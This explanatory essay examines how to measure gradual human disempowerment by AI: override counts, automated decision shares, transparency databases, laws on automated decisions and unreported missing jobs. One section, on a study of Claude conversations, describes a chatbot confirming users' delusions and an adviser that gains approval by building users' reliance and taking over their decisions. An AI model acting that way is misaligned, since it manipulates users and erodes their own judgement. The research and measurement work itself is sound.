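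An uncertain baseline makes the false alarm rate uncertain too. Heidema and colleagues tested their charts on cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travellers returning from 86 countries. They used 2014–2016 as the baseline and looked for outbreaks from 2017 to 2023. When they treated the estimated baseline as exact, the charts raised 26 alarms, of which 12 were false. When they allowed for its uncertainty, the charts raised 10 alarms, of which one was false, but detected nine real outbreaks instead of 14.

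Charts that track declines have an added difficulty with rare acts, because a count can't go below zero. Where chikungunya is rare, three cases in a month can be a striking sign of an increase. But if an office normally makes one override a year, the strongest sign of a decline in any month is a count of zero, which is normal for most months anyway.

Hospitals mostly use CUSUM charts to catch a rise in something bad. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a two-sided version for surgeons, with one score for deteriorating care and another for improving care. If an agency copied this design and counted each override as a software error, the chart would show an improvement when caseworkers paid less attention and overrode the software less often.

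### Bayes' rule for silence

Even a long silence is evidence only by comparison with some other explanation. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. For two explanations A and B,

odds of A over B after the silence = odds before × P(silence if A) / P(silence if B)

If caseworkers have stopped checking, the chance of finding no overrides in 300 claims is 100%. If they still override 2% of suggestions, as before, the chance is about 0.23%. The silence therefore multiplies the odds that they have stopped checking, rather than carried on as before, by about 430.

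That sounds overwhelming, but "nothing has changed" is rarely the explanation that a manager would offer. She would more likely argue that the software has improved. Suppose that an alert caseworker would now overrule only 0.5% of suggestions, and that an analyst begins by thinking this quite likely:

| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of no overrides in 300 claims | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
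| Nothing has changed | 30% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| The software has improved and caseworkers are alert | 60% | 22% | 57% |
| Caseworkers have stopped checking | 10% | 100% | 43% |

The silence almost rules out the first explanation and makes inattention much more likely, but the manager's account is still slightly more probable than inattention. If the software were so good that alert caseworkers would overrule only 0.1% of suggestions, the chance of silence under her account would be 74%, and the probability that caseworkers had stopped checking would rise only from 10% to 18%.

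A larger sample would help to some extent. After 1,000 claims without an override, a fall in the software's error rate to 0.5% would be a poor explanation, because attentive caseworkers would have under a 1% chance of finding no errors. But no number of claims without an override can rule out perfect software, so the analyst would also have to test the caseworkers' attention, for instance by placing claims with known errors among the real ones.

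The same reasoning applies to alarms. Winkler and colleagues became interested in zero counts when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. Hers was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the test never gave false positives, as that record suggested, she certainly had the disorder. But the disorder affects only about one baby in 250,000. If the false positive rate was at the rule of three's upper limit, her chance of having it was about 2%. Using everything they knew about the test, Winkler and colleagues estimated 5%, so the supposedly cautious upper limit had given the more reassuring answer. An office could make the same mistake by taking the 1% limit from its 300 claims to mean that caseworkers probably still overrule 1% of suggestions.

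### Watching hundreds of indicators

Detecting gradual disempowerment means watching many kinds of act in many offices, and some of them will go quiet by chance. The 12 rare overrides that stopped in month 24 gave a p of 0.008, or about 1 in 130. An agency that tracked 130 such acts, all continuing as before, would expect about one gap that unlikely. The p-value therefore greatly overstates the evidence if someone picks out the quietest series and then tests it.

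Suppose an agency watches 500 indicators with 90 expected events each, and 20 of them have really fallen by 25%. At the 5% level, with 80% power, it will detect about 16 of the real falls and get about 24 false alarms from the other 480 indicators, so about 60% of its alarms will be false. If it requires a p-value below 0.001, it will usually get no false alarms or one, but it will detect only about four of the 20 falls. To restore 80% power at this stricter level, it would need about 233 expected events per indicator instead of 90.

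The English healthcare regulator faced a far larger version of this problem when it monitored excess deaths. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a system covering about 1,200 groups of patients in each of 160 hospital trusts, or potentially some 200,000 charts. They aimed to keep the false discovery rate, the proportion of alarms that are false, below 10%, because trying to prevent every false alarm would have made real problems almost impossible to detect. This meant a threshold near 0.001. The system produced 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008. After checking for quirks in the data or in the mix of patients, the regulator pursued 42 with the trusts.

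An alarm does not show what caused it. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of newborns' health scores, recommends that every investigation begin by checking the data. But organisations can also blame the data when the problem is real. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust had been triggering alerts since mid-2007 and repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess mortality and many organisational failures.

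Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients, might have been caught earlier if someone had charted his patients' deaths. But in a pilot study, many other doctors' charts gave similar signals for innocent reasons, such as looking after elderly people in care homes. An agency that tracked overrides would likewise find that some offices had unusually few because they handled simple claims, and it would be unfair to accuse their caseworkers of inattention.

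Strict thresholds can also miss a small decline across many indicators, which matters particularly for gradual disempowerment. If all 500 indicators fell by 5%, only about two would trigger an alarm at the 0.001 level, hardly more than chance would produce. Their combined total, though, would be 2,250 events short of the expected 45,000, more than ten times the usual chance variation. An agency should therefore test the total as well as each indicator. However, the same shortfall would appear without any real decline if every baseline were 5% too high.

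## Which decisions are people no longer making?

If people are giving up decisions, the most direct sign should be a rise in the automated share, the proportion of decisions of a given kind that an organisation settles without a human judgement:

automated share = decisions settled without a human judgement / all decisions of that kind

Both numbers are hard to get, because the first depends on what counts as a human judgement and the second requires a record of every decision, including those no person saw.

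### From suggestion to execution

People often say that AI "made" a decision when it only influenced one. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and want organisations to keep an auditable chain of records with minimum fields for each stage. In the benefits office, software could take part in at least four ways:

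| What the software does | What the caseworker does |
|---|---|
| Suggests an outcome | Reads the claim and enters an outcome herself |
| Ranks the claims | Decides claims from the top of the list, and may never reach the bottom |
| Sets a default | Has until Friday to object, or the software's outcome takes effect |
| Executes the decision | Never sees the claim |

Ranking is easy to overlook when counting automated decisions. Suppose software scores 10,000 claims for possible mistakes and caseworkers have time to check 500. People carry out every check, so the automated share of checks is zero. But the software's scores determined which 500 claims people checked and, in effect, that nobody would look at the other 9,500.

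When the software's outcome takes effect by default unless a caseworker objects, the automated share depends heavily on what counts as a human decision. Suppose caseworkers open 1,500 of the 10,000 claims before the deadline and change 100. The automated share is 0% if a human decision means that the office assigned a caseworker to the claim, 85% if it means that someone opened the claim, and 99% if it means that someone changed the outcome. The second definition seems the most reasonable, since a caseworker who reads a claim and agrees with the software has still made a decision. However, it also counts claims that caseworkers open and approve as a formality, without judging them.

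### The vanishing trial

People have stopped making one kind of decision on a large scale before, and software had little to do with it. Judges and juries in American federal courts used to decide a much larger share of civil cases at trial. *The Vanishing Trial* (Galanter, 2004) reports that the share of civil cases ending in trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002.

The number of trials fell much less than the share of cases that went to trial. Courts held 5,802 civil trials in 1962 and 4,569 in 2002, while the number of civil cases they closed rose from about 50,000 a year to about 259,000. At the 1962 rate, there would have been about 29,800 trials in 2002, about 25,000 more than were held.

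The 1962 rate may be the wrong baseline, because the mix of cases changed. In the early 1980s, for example, the government brought many suits to recover student loans and overpaid veterans' benefits, and few of these needed a trial. But trial rates fell in every major category of case, so the change in mix can't fully explain the decline.

Judges also decided more cases by summary judgment, ruling without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. Stephen Burbank's *Vanishing Trials and Summary Judgment in Federal Civil Cases* (2004) estimates that the share of cases ending this way plausibly rose from about 1.8% in 1960 to about 7.7% in 2000. That rise equals more than half of the fall in the share of cases that went to trial, although some of the cases decided this way might otherwise have settled. Trials had also become more expensive, and judges increasingly saw it as their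 job to encourage settlement. Arbitration clauses in contracts sent other disputes to private arbitrators, and those never filed in court are missing from the counts of both trials and cases.

When a dispute doesn't go to trial, the two sides may settle it themselves, a judge may decide it by summary judgment, or an arbitrator may decide it, usually in private. People still make the decision in each case, so the decline of trials is not an example of humanity losing control. But juries lost much of their influence, and the public lost many of the hearings where it could watch disputes being decided.

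The decline drew little notice for a long time, although the federal courts published the figures every year. One reason is that the number of trials rose at first, peaking at 12,529 in 1985, so a trial lawyer in the 1970s would have seen more trials. Public debate then was mostly about Americans suing one another too much, which made fewer trials sound like a solution. Each settlement also suited the people who agreed to it. Galanter's study came out of a project by the American Bar Association's litigation section, some forty years after the share began to fall.

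Few automated decisions are as well documented as this one. For decades, the courts had counted how often the same act happened and how many cases could have led to it. But nobody had divided the first number by the second and asked why the rate kept falling.

### Removing posts and products

The largest public record of automated decisions covers what people post and sell online. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts something must send the user a statement of reasons and file it in a public database. The platform must state whether it used software to detect the item and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

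In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.80 billion content moderation decisions from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. The platforms had marked 43% of them as fully automated, or about 1.6 billion in total and 9 million a day.

The number of missing human decisions is probably far smaller than 1.6 billion. If a person needed half a minute for each of the 1.6 billion, the work would occupy about 17,000 full-time moderators. The largest platforms could probably afford that, but they would more likely have restricted far fewer items if they had to pay someone to consider each one. The database also begins in September 2023, long after the big platforms started to automate moderation, so it doesn't cover a time when people made most of the decisions.

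The 43% also depends on which platforms file the most statements. According to the website *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a few marketplaces dominate the total, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Suppose a marketplace files 300 million statements a month and a group of social networks together files another 300 million, and that 30% of the marketplace's decisions and 70% of the networks' are fully automated. The overall automated share is 50%. If the marketplace doubles its removals, the share drops to 43%, even though no platform has changed how it decides. An analyst should therefore follow one platform and one type of decision at a time.

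Even when platforms must report whether a decision was automated, their answers may be unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined all 630 million statements about moderation decisions that eight large social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, but described extensive automated moderation in the summary reports that the EU's Digital Services Act also requires.

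The platforms' two sets of figures should match, and in several cases they don't even agree on how many decisions there were. These are the restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative under their terms and conditions:

| Platform | Restrictions in the database | Restrictions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
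| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

The two totals for YouTube's advertisements were almost the same, at 49.0 million and 48.3 million, but the automated shares differed widely. By the measure that Trujillo and colleagues used, they differed as much as 90% and 23% do. A platform could close a gap like that by changing how it fills in a form, and it would then look as if the platform had suddenly handed decisions to machines or returned them to human moderators.

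Filing dates can mislead too. Half of TikTok's statements arrived more than about 18 days after the decision, and half of X's more than about 31. X filed almost nothing during the first 56 days of the period, and TikTok filed nothing on 36 days. An analyst who counted statements by filing date would mistake these delays for a halt in moderation.

The database also covers only decisions to restrict something. If software scans a post and leaves it up, or dismisses a complaint about it, the platform files no statement. So a platform that stopped having people read complaints, and left more posts up, might file fewer statements of every kind with no change in its automated share. The summary reports give some idea of how much the software misses. Facebook reported that its automated systems caught 52% of the content they should have caught, and TikTok reported 94%.

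### Registers and surveys

Governments have started to list the AI systems they use, but these lists don't count decisions. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly. A record describes the tool's purpose, how staff use it, what human review there is and how someone can appeal. It also has a field for how often staff use the tool, but nothing to show how often they disagree with it.

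The number of records mostly measures how well departments comply. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that there had been only 33 records by that January, almost a year after the government announced that the standard would be mandatory for central departments. If the number triples, the most likely reason is that officials have completed overdue records.

American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI use cases. The combined 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 when first published that December, more than twice as many as the year before. Agencies must also identify uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to take part, so the inventories leave out some of the decisions that worry Fujimoto and Benz most.

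In either system, the benefits office would have one entry for its software, and the entry would not have to change when officials stop overriding the software. It would also look much like the entry for a tool that a handful of officials use twice a month. A register is still useful because analysts have to know that an office has the software before they can ask for records of its overrides.

Surveys of firms cover more of the economy, but in even less detail. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20.0% of firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. This figure counts a firm that uses AI to transcribe its meetings the same as one that lets AI approve every loan. Statistics offices could ask firms how many decisions of a particular kind are made without a person looking at them, but the manager who fills in the form may not know.

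### What the law makes organisations write down

The best-known European rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In both of these cases, the person can demand that a human intervene.

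Under the GDPR, organisations must tell people that they make solely automated decisions, but not how many they make or how many people ask for a human to step in. An applicant may learn how a bank decided her loan, but nobody outside the bank can work out what share of its loan decisions are automated. Some decisions may not be disclosed at all, because Article 22 covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee approves each outcome, the bank can argue that the article doesn't apply. The EU's Court of Justice made this argument harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

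In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The change would have made clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the European network of digital rights groups EDRi, describes this as weakening a key safeguard. Member states seemed to agree, since their first compromise text appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

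Member states have since agreed their negotiating position, as the Council of the EU announced on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 applies as it stands until the Council and Parliament agree on a text and that text takes effect.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with looser rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which have applied since February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions about people by software alone in most cases, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

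Under the Act, an organisation no longer has to find an exception before it automates an ordinary decision, so it has less reason to document why it replaced a person. But more automated decisions should now come with a notice, and an organisation could easily count its notices. It could also count requests for human intervention and how often the human changed the outcome, which would be close to an override rate. The Act does not require it to publish any of these counts.

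California's new law comes closer to recording decisions that software mostly made. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on September 30, 2026. It applies from July 1, 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

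Employers may still rely primarily on an automated system if a person corroborates its output. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, the employer may not rely on it. The employer must give an employee who loses her job a notice stating that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision.

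A regulator that collected these notices could count the dismissals that began with software, but not the ones a reviewer prevented, because an employee who keeps her job gets no notice. Suppose a company's software recommends 100 dismissals a year and its reviewer rejects 20 of them. The company sends 80 notices, or 100 if the reviewer stops rejecting any. But it would also send 100 if the software recommended 125 dismissals and the reviewer still rejected a fifth of them, so the regulator couldn't tell from the notices alone that the reviewer had stopped.

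The law also leaves employers room to decide which dismissals to report. It distinguishes between relying solely and relying primarily on software, as did an earlier bill, SB 7. The law firm Fisher Phillips noted that there was no clear guidance on where one became the other in SB 7. Newsom vetoed that bill, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists the veto as sustained in March 2026. The boundary between relying primarily on software and using it as one factor among several matters more for the record of dismissals, because an employer who says it was only one factor doesn't have to send a notice. The penalty for a violation is $500.

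The bill narrowed as it moved through the legislature. The June version, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), also covered "deactivation", as when an app locks out a driver. The official summary of the final version mentions only the discipline and termination of employees. This omission is significant because app drivers may well be the workers whose dismissal is most likely to involve no human. An earlier draft also entitled workers to a copy of the last 12 months of their data, but the final version gives them only a description of it.

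### Personal decisions handed to a chatbot

None of these laws or registers covers the decisions people make about their own lives. If someone lets a chatbot decide whether she should leave her husband, the only record is the conversation. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, is the largest study so far of what such conversations contain. Two of its four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the other two had worked on "Gradual Disempowerment".

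The study covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. It defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment rather than disempowerment itself.

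Two of the researchers' three categories concern decisions. In the first, users leave moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking it whether they are a good person. In the second, they hand over actions that involve their values. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, appeared to send them unchanged, and came back for the next message. The researchers rated cases in this category as moderate if someone regularly delegated significant but isolated decisions, and severe if they delegated many decisions across different parts of their life. The third category is distorted beliefs, as when the chatbot confirms a user's delusion.

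No person read the 1.5 million conversations. A small AI model first removed those that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on the four-level scale, but the model could still have confused neighbouring levels. Since moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, rating even a small fraction of them as severe could make the estimated rate of severe cases much too high.

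Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe delegation of moral judgements or actions was less common, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Including moderate cases raises the figures considerably. Moderate or severe delegation of actions appeared in 13,172 conversations, just under 1% of the sample. The combined rate for all three categories was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health, and below 1% in those about software development, which made up some 40% of all use.

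The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who sent a message the chatbot had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". They found such signs involving users' actions in 0.018% of conversations, which would be about 18,000 a day at the study's illustrative scale of 100 million daily conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't go back and tell it.

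The trend data come from more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Part of the rise came from more conversations about personal matters, but the share also rose within those topics.

This is weak evidence that people in general were handing over more decisions. Users who rate conversations are not typical, and the mix of people who do so may have changed over the year. For instance, as the chatbot made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have rated it to complain, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated. Users may also have become more willing to tell it about their problems. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models,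 but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

Users gave a higher proportion of thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, but they rated these conversations well below average when they had already acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret. A company that judged its chatbot by immediate approval would therefore have little reason to discourage people from handing decisions over. This fits Oberman's model of an adviser that gains by building reliance.

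The study can't show how many personal decisions people no longer make, because it has no baseline. Someone who asks Claude whether to end a relationship might otherwise have decided alone, or might have asked her sister or an astrologer. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person over time, and they had no record of decisions users made without opening the app. Estimating the share of personal decisions that are automated would require a sample of people to keep diaries, repeatedly over several years, of their important decisions and how they reached them. Ideally, the diaries would have started before chatbots became common.

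## Which jobs were never created?

People make most decisions on behalf of others as part of a job, so employers can reduce human decision-making by opening fewer posts, without changing anyone's powers. This is hard to see because a post that was never opened may leave no trace except a line that a manager deleted from a draft budget. A dismissal, by contrast, leaves an end date on the payroll, and the worker may claim unemployment benefit and can complain to a union or a newspaper.

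When two caseworkers retired from the benefits office, it advertised neither post. Its payroll shows two retirements, which is normal, but not the two people who would have been hired to replace them.

### More than a wage

When a job is never created, someone misses out on income, but people can also lose influence. A caseworker can use her discretion, for instance to accept a late form because the claimant was in hospital, and she can refuse an instruction. If a minister quietly wanted the office to reject every claim from one district, forty caseworkers would have to go along with it, and any of them could object or call a journalist. If the office had four caseworkers and a software supplier, far fewer people could stand in the way. Nobody would have to be overruled for this check to weaken, because the office would simply not have hired the other caseworkers. The check is part of the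 hold over institutions that Kulveit and colleagues think people will lose.

Junior posts also train people for senior ones. Suppose the office takes on five trainees a year, and one in five becomes a supervisor after about ten years. If it stops hiring trainees, it will still promote one supervisor a year for the next decade, so a count of senior staff will show no change until there is nobody left to promote. In an interview quoted in Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked how people would reach mid-career if employers eliminated the "front end of the pipeline".

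Jobs differ greatly in how much influence they carry. One auditor who can refuse to sign the accounts has more influence than ten people who copy addresses from one screen to another. Counting missing jobs gives each one equal weight, so an analyst also needs to know what people in those jobs would have been allowed to decide.

### A box that nobody ticked

Federal and state laws known as WARN acts generally require American employers to warn workers and officials before a mass layoff. In March 2025, New York began asking on its notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box has to name the technology.

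By the end of January 2026, employers had filed about 750 notices, and none had ticked the box. In mid-May, the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported that still none had, after notices from more than 160 companies. On December 3, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job in layoffs* (2026) also gave the figure as zero, but this was for the first year of the new form and was not an updated count.

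None of the 750 notices had the box ticked, so by the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of ticking is 0.4%. American employers attributed about 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. At that rate, about 37 of New York's notices would have been ticked. The comparison is rough, because Challenger counts jobs across the whole country and a few large companies can account for many of them, but chance can't explain a gap this size.

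The 0.4% limit applies to how often employers tick the box, which may be very different from how often automation contributes to a layoff. If automation contributed to a third of the 750 layoffs and employers admitted this one time in a hundred, there would be an 8% chance of no ticks. The zero is therefore weak evidence about automation unless someone can show that employers usually answer the question truthfully.

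There are good reasons to doubt that they do. New York changed the form but not the law behind it, and the National Law Review suggests that employers may therefore not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether automation must be the only cause of the layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". An empty box is also ambiguous, because employers leave it empty whether they mean "no" or skipped the question.

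Even if employers filed every notice honestly, the notices would not show the posts that employers never opened, because only a layoff, closure or similar event triggers a notice. In California, a layoff requires a notice only if it affects at least 50 people within 30 days at a site that employs 75 or more. A company there could leave 500 posts unfilled without having to file a notice.

### California's missing notice

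California came close to requiring employers to report jobs they stop filling. The version of Senate Bill 951 before legislators in July 2026 required employers to notify the state when they permanently ended hiring for an occupation because of AI or other automation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) describes a dispute over the wording. The draft applied only if automation was the sole cause, which the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, argued was nearly impossible to establish. The group cited New York's empty boxes as evidence. The committee agreed that a layoff was unlikely to have a single cause, and the bill's author, Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, accepted a looser test of "in whole or in substantial part". Reyes also agreed to clarify that a company could count as having ended hiring for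 a job even if it still employed people who did it.

Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 30 without the notice requirement. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), still defines a "technological cessation in hiring", but employers don't have to report one. Instead, the state's Employment Development Department must send the legislature a report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028. The report must include at least one of four listed items. One is recommendations for a future notice, but another is a summary of existing research, so the department could comply without collecting any new figures from employers. The section expires a year after that deadline.

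The definition is still one of the clearest attempts to define a missing job in law, but it covers only a permanent end to hiring. It excludes a company that used to hire fifty trainees a year and now hires two, as well as a start-up that has never hired a trainee.

The Act does improve layoff notices. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, the employer must say so at the top of the notice and list the number of jobs, the tasks to be automated and the type of technology. The department must publish summaries every quarter. The size thresholds and penalties stay the same, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, but the enacted text doesn't contain one. According to GovBuddy, most Californian laws without their own date take effect on the following January 1.

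Connecticut's Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act took effect in October 2026. According to Giella, layoff notices there must now address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. Like New York's form, this requirement doesn't capture employers that dismiss nobody, since they have no notice to file.

### "Occupied at any point during the prior quarter"

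The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), S. 3108, would count some unfilled posts. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the bill in the US Senate on November 5, 2025. It would require listed companies, federal agencies and private companies chosen by the Labor Department to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also report posts they had decided not to fill because AI had taken over the work, but only posts "occupied at any point during the prior quarter".

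That condition makes the figure easier to check, because someone recently held each post, but it also excludes a lot of posts. The accounting firm that used to hire two school-leavers every September might report none. If each year's trainees move up to permanent jobs in March, then by the time the firm decides in September to stop hiring, the trainee posts have already been empty for the whole of the prior quarter, April to June. A company could also leave a post vacant for six months, without ever deciding anything, until the post no longer qualifies.

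A post that qualifies would normally appear in the figures only once. If an agency abolishes ten posts in 2027, it reports ten that year and none in 2028, even though it still employs ten fewer people than it would have.

The Senate sent the bill to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. The House version of the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), which Representative Steven Horsford introduced with two colleagues in June, has the same condition. In early December, Giella still listed both among the bills before Congress. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

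New York's legislature has passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act. It would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to give yearly estimates of workers displaced, hours cut and posts not refilled because of AI, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The bill covers "positions previously filled" and does not limit these to the last quarter, so the accounting firm would have to report its two trainee posts. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by September 4, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that its supporters were pressing her to sign.

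None of these rules would count posts that an employer would have added. Take an invented company with 100 junior analysts. Normally 20 leave each year, and the company replaces all of them and adds 10 new posts, so it hires 30 people. After installing AI it hires five. Compared with its usual pattern, 25 hires are missing:

| Rule | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Layoff notices in New York, California and Connecticut | Nothing, because it dismissed nobody |
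| California's draft notice on hiring | Nothing, because it still hires some analysts |
| S. 3108 | At most 15 unfilled posts |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | At most 15 unfilled posts |

The ten posts that the company would have added do not appear in any records. Many of the missing posts would probably have come from growth, since managers can more easily forgo a new post than leave an existing one unfilled.

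In the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), a New York senator objects that nobody can know whether AI prevented a hire. This is a fair criticism of asking employers for causes, which they may not know or want to disclose, but a weaker one of asking for numbers. A law could require employers to report how many posts they left unfilled for any reason, and researchers could then compare companies that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't. Similarly, the economist Anders Humlum, in Chicago Policy Review, would use employers' own explanations as an "initial flag" and favours requiring AI companies to disclose usage by industry, since they already have that data.

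### What employers tell investors

Employers that leave the box empty in New York mention AI much more readily in public. Giella reports that by the end of November, Challenger had counted 142,393 job cuts announced in 2026 for which employers cited AI. That was 21% of all cuts, and 2.6 times the 54,694 at the same point in 2025.

These numbers depend on a few large announcements. Challenger's total for 2025 was 54,836, so employers attributed only 142 cuts to AI that December. In 2026, AI-attributed cuts jumped in November after three quiet months. The firm's chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, noted that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, not only technology companies. AI's share of cuts rose partly because employers announced fewer cuts overall. If 142,393 is 21% of all announced cuts, the total was about 680,000, compared with about 1.2 million in 2025.

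Public statements probably overstate AI's role in layoffs, while New York's form probably understates it. Blaming AI makes a company look modern, whereas blaming weak sales makes it look in trouble. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, cited by the California Assembly committee, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". Giving the same explanation on a government form would not impress investors and could bring bad publicity or new obligations. The true number of layoffs caused by AI is probably somewhere between zero and Challenger's total, a range too wide to be very useful.

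Challenger's figure also leaves out most of the jobs at issue here, because it counts cuts. Unions told the California committee that Salesforce, a business software company, had laid off 4,000 customer support staff and frozen hiring of lawyers and software engineers. A count of cuts would include the support staff but not the engineers Salesforce didn't hire, and the company may not know how many it would have hired.

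### Estimating the missing hires

Researchers compare groups of workers so that they don't have to rely on what employers admit. *No Widespread Displacement*, published in August 2026 by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower relative to their peers. It did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

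The study continues work from 2025 that used monthly payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers. The researchers sorted occupations by exposure to AI, partly using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. They then compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same company in the same month, to cancel out anything that affected all of the company's young staff equally. According to Chicago Policy Review, the 2025 work found a 16% relative decline in employment for young workers in the more exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

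A relative decline of 19% is measured against the number of jobs there would have been if employment had grown as it did for the workers' peers. Suppose there were 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs and employment of their peers grew by 5%. The expected number would be 1,050, and a shortfall of 19% leaves about 850. About 200 jobs are therefore missing, although the number employed fell by only about 150, or 15%.

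The gap can also overstate the loss, because people who can't get one job often take another. Suppose there are 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and 100 of the first group end up in the second. The gap between the groups is now 18% (900 against 1,100), but only 10% of the exposed jobs are missing and nobody is out of work. Graduates' incomes may not suffer badly, but the effect on human influence depends on the jobs involved, since a would-be loan officer who works in a café has lost the chance to decide who gets a loan.

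Employment figures don't show whether employers dismissed young workers or hired fewer of them. Reduced hiring alone can cause a large fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds, because everyone leaves that age group within four years. If people join a company at 22 and stay, a 20% cut in hiring will make the group 5% smaller after one year and 20% smaller after four.

Researchers have to follow individual workers to tell whether a firm has fewer junior staff because it hired fewer or because more left. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) did this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using résumés and job adverts that covered about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They classed a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to introduce generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other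 firms, while senior employment kept rising. The fall came mainly from slower hiring rather than more departures.

This is the best match for a job that nobody created, but the study has a weakness in how it identifies adopters. Firms that advertise for AI specialists are not typical and may have had other plans to change their workforce. The comparison group would also include firms whose staff use chatbots without any specialist, which would tend to hide part of the effect.

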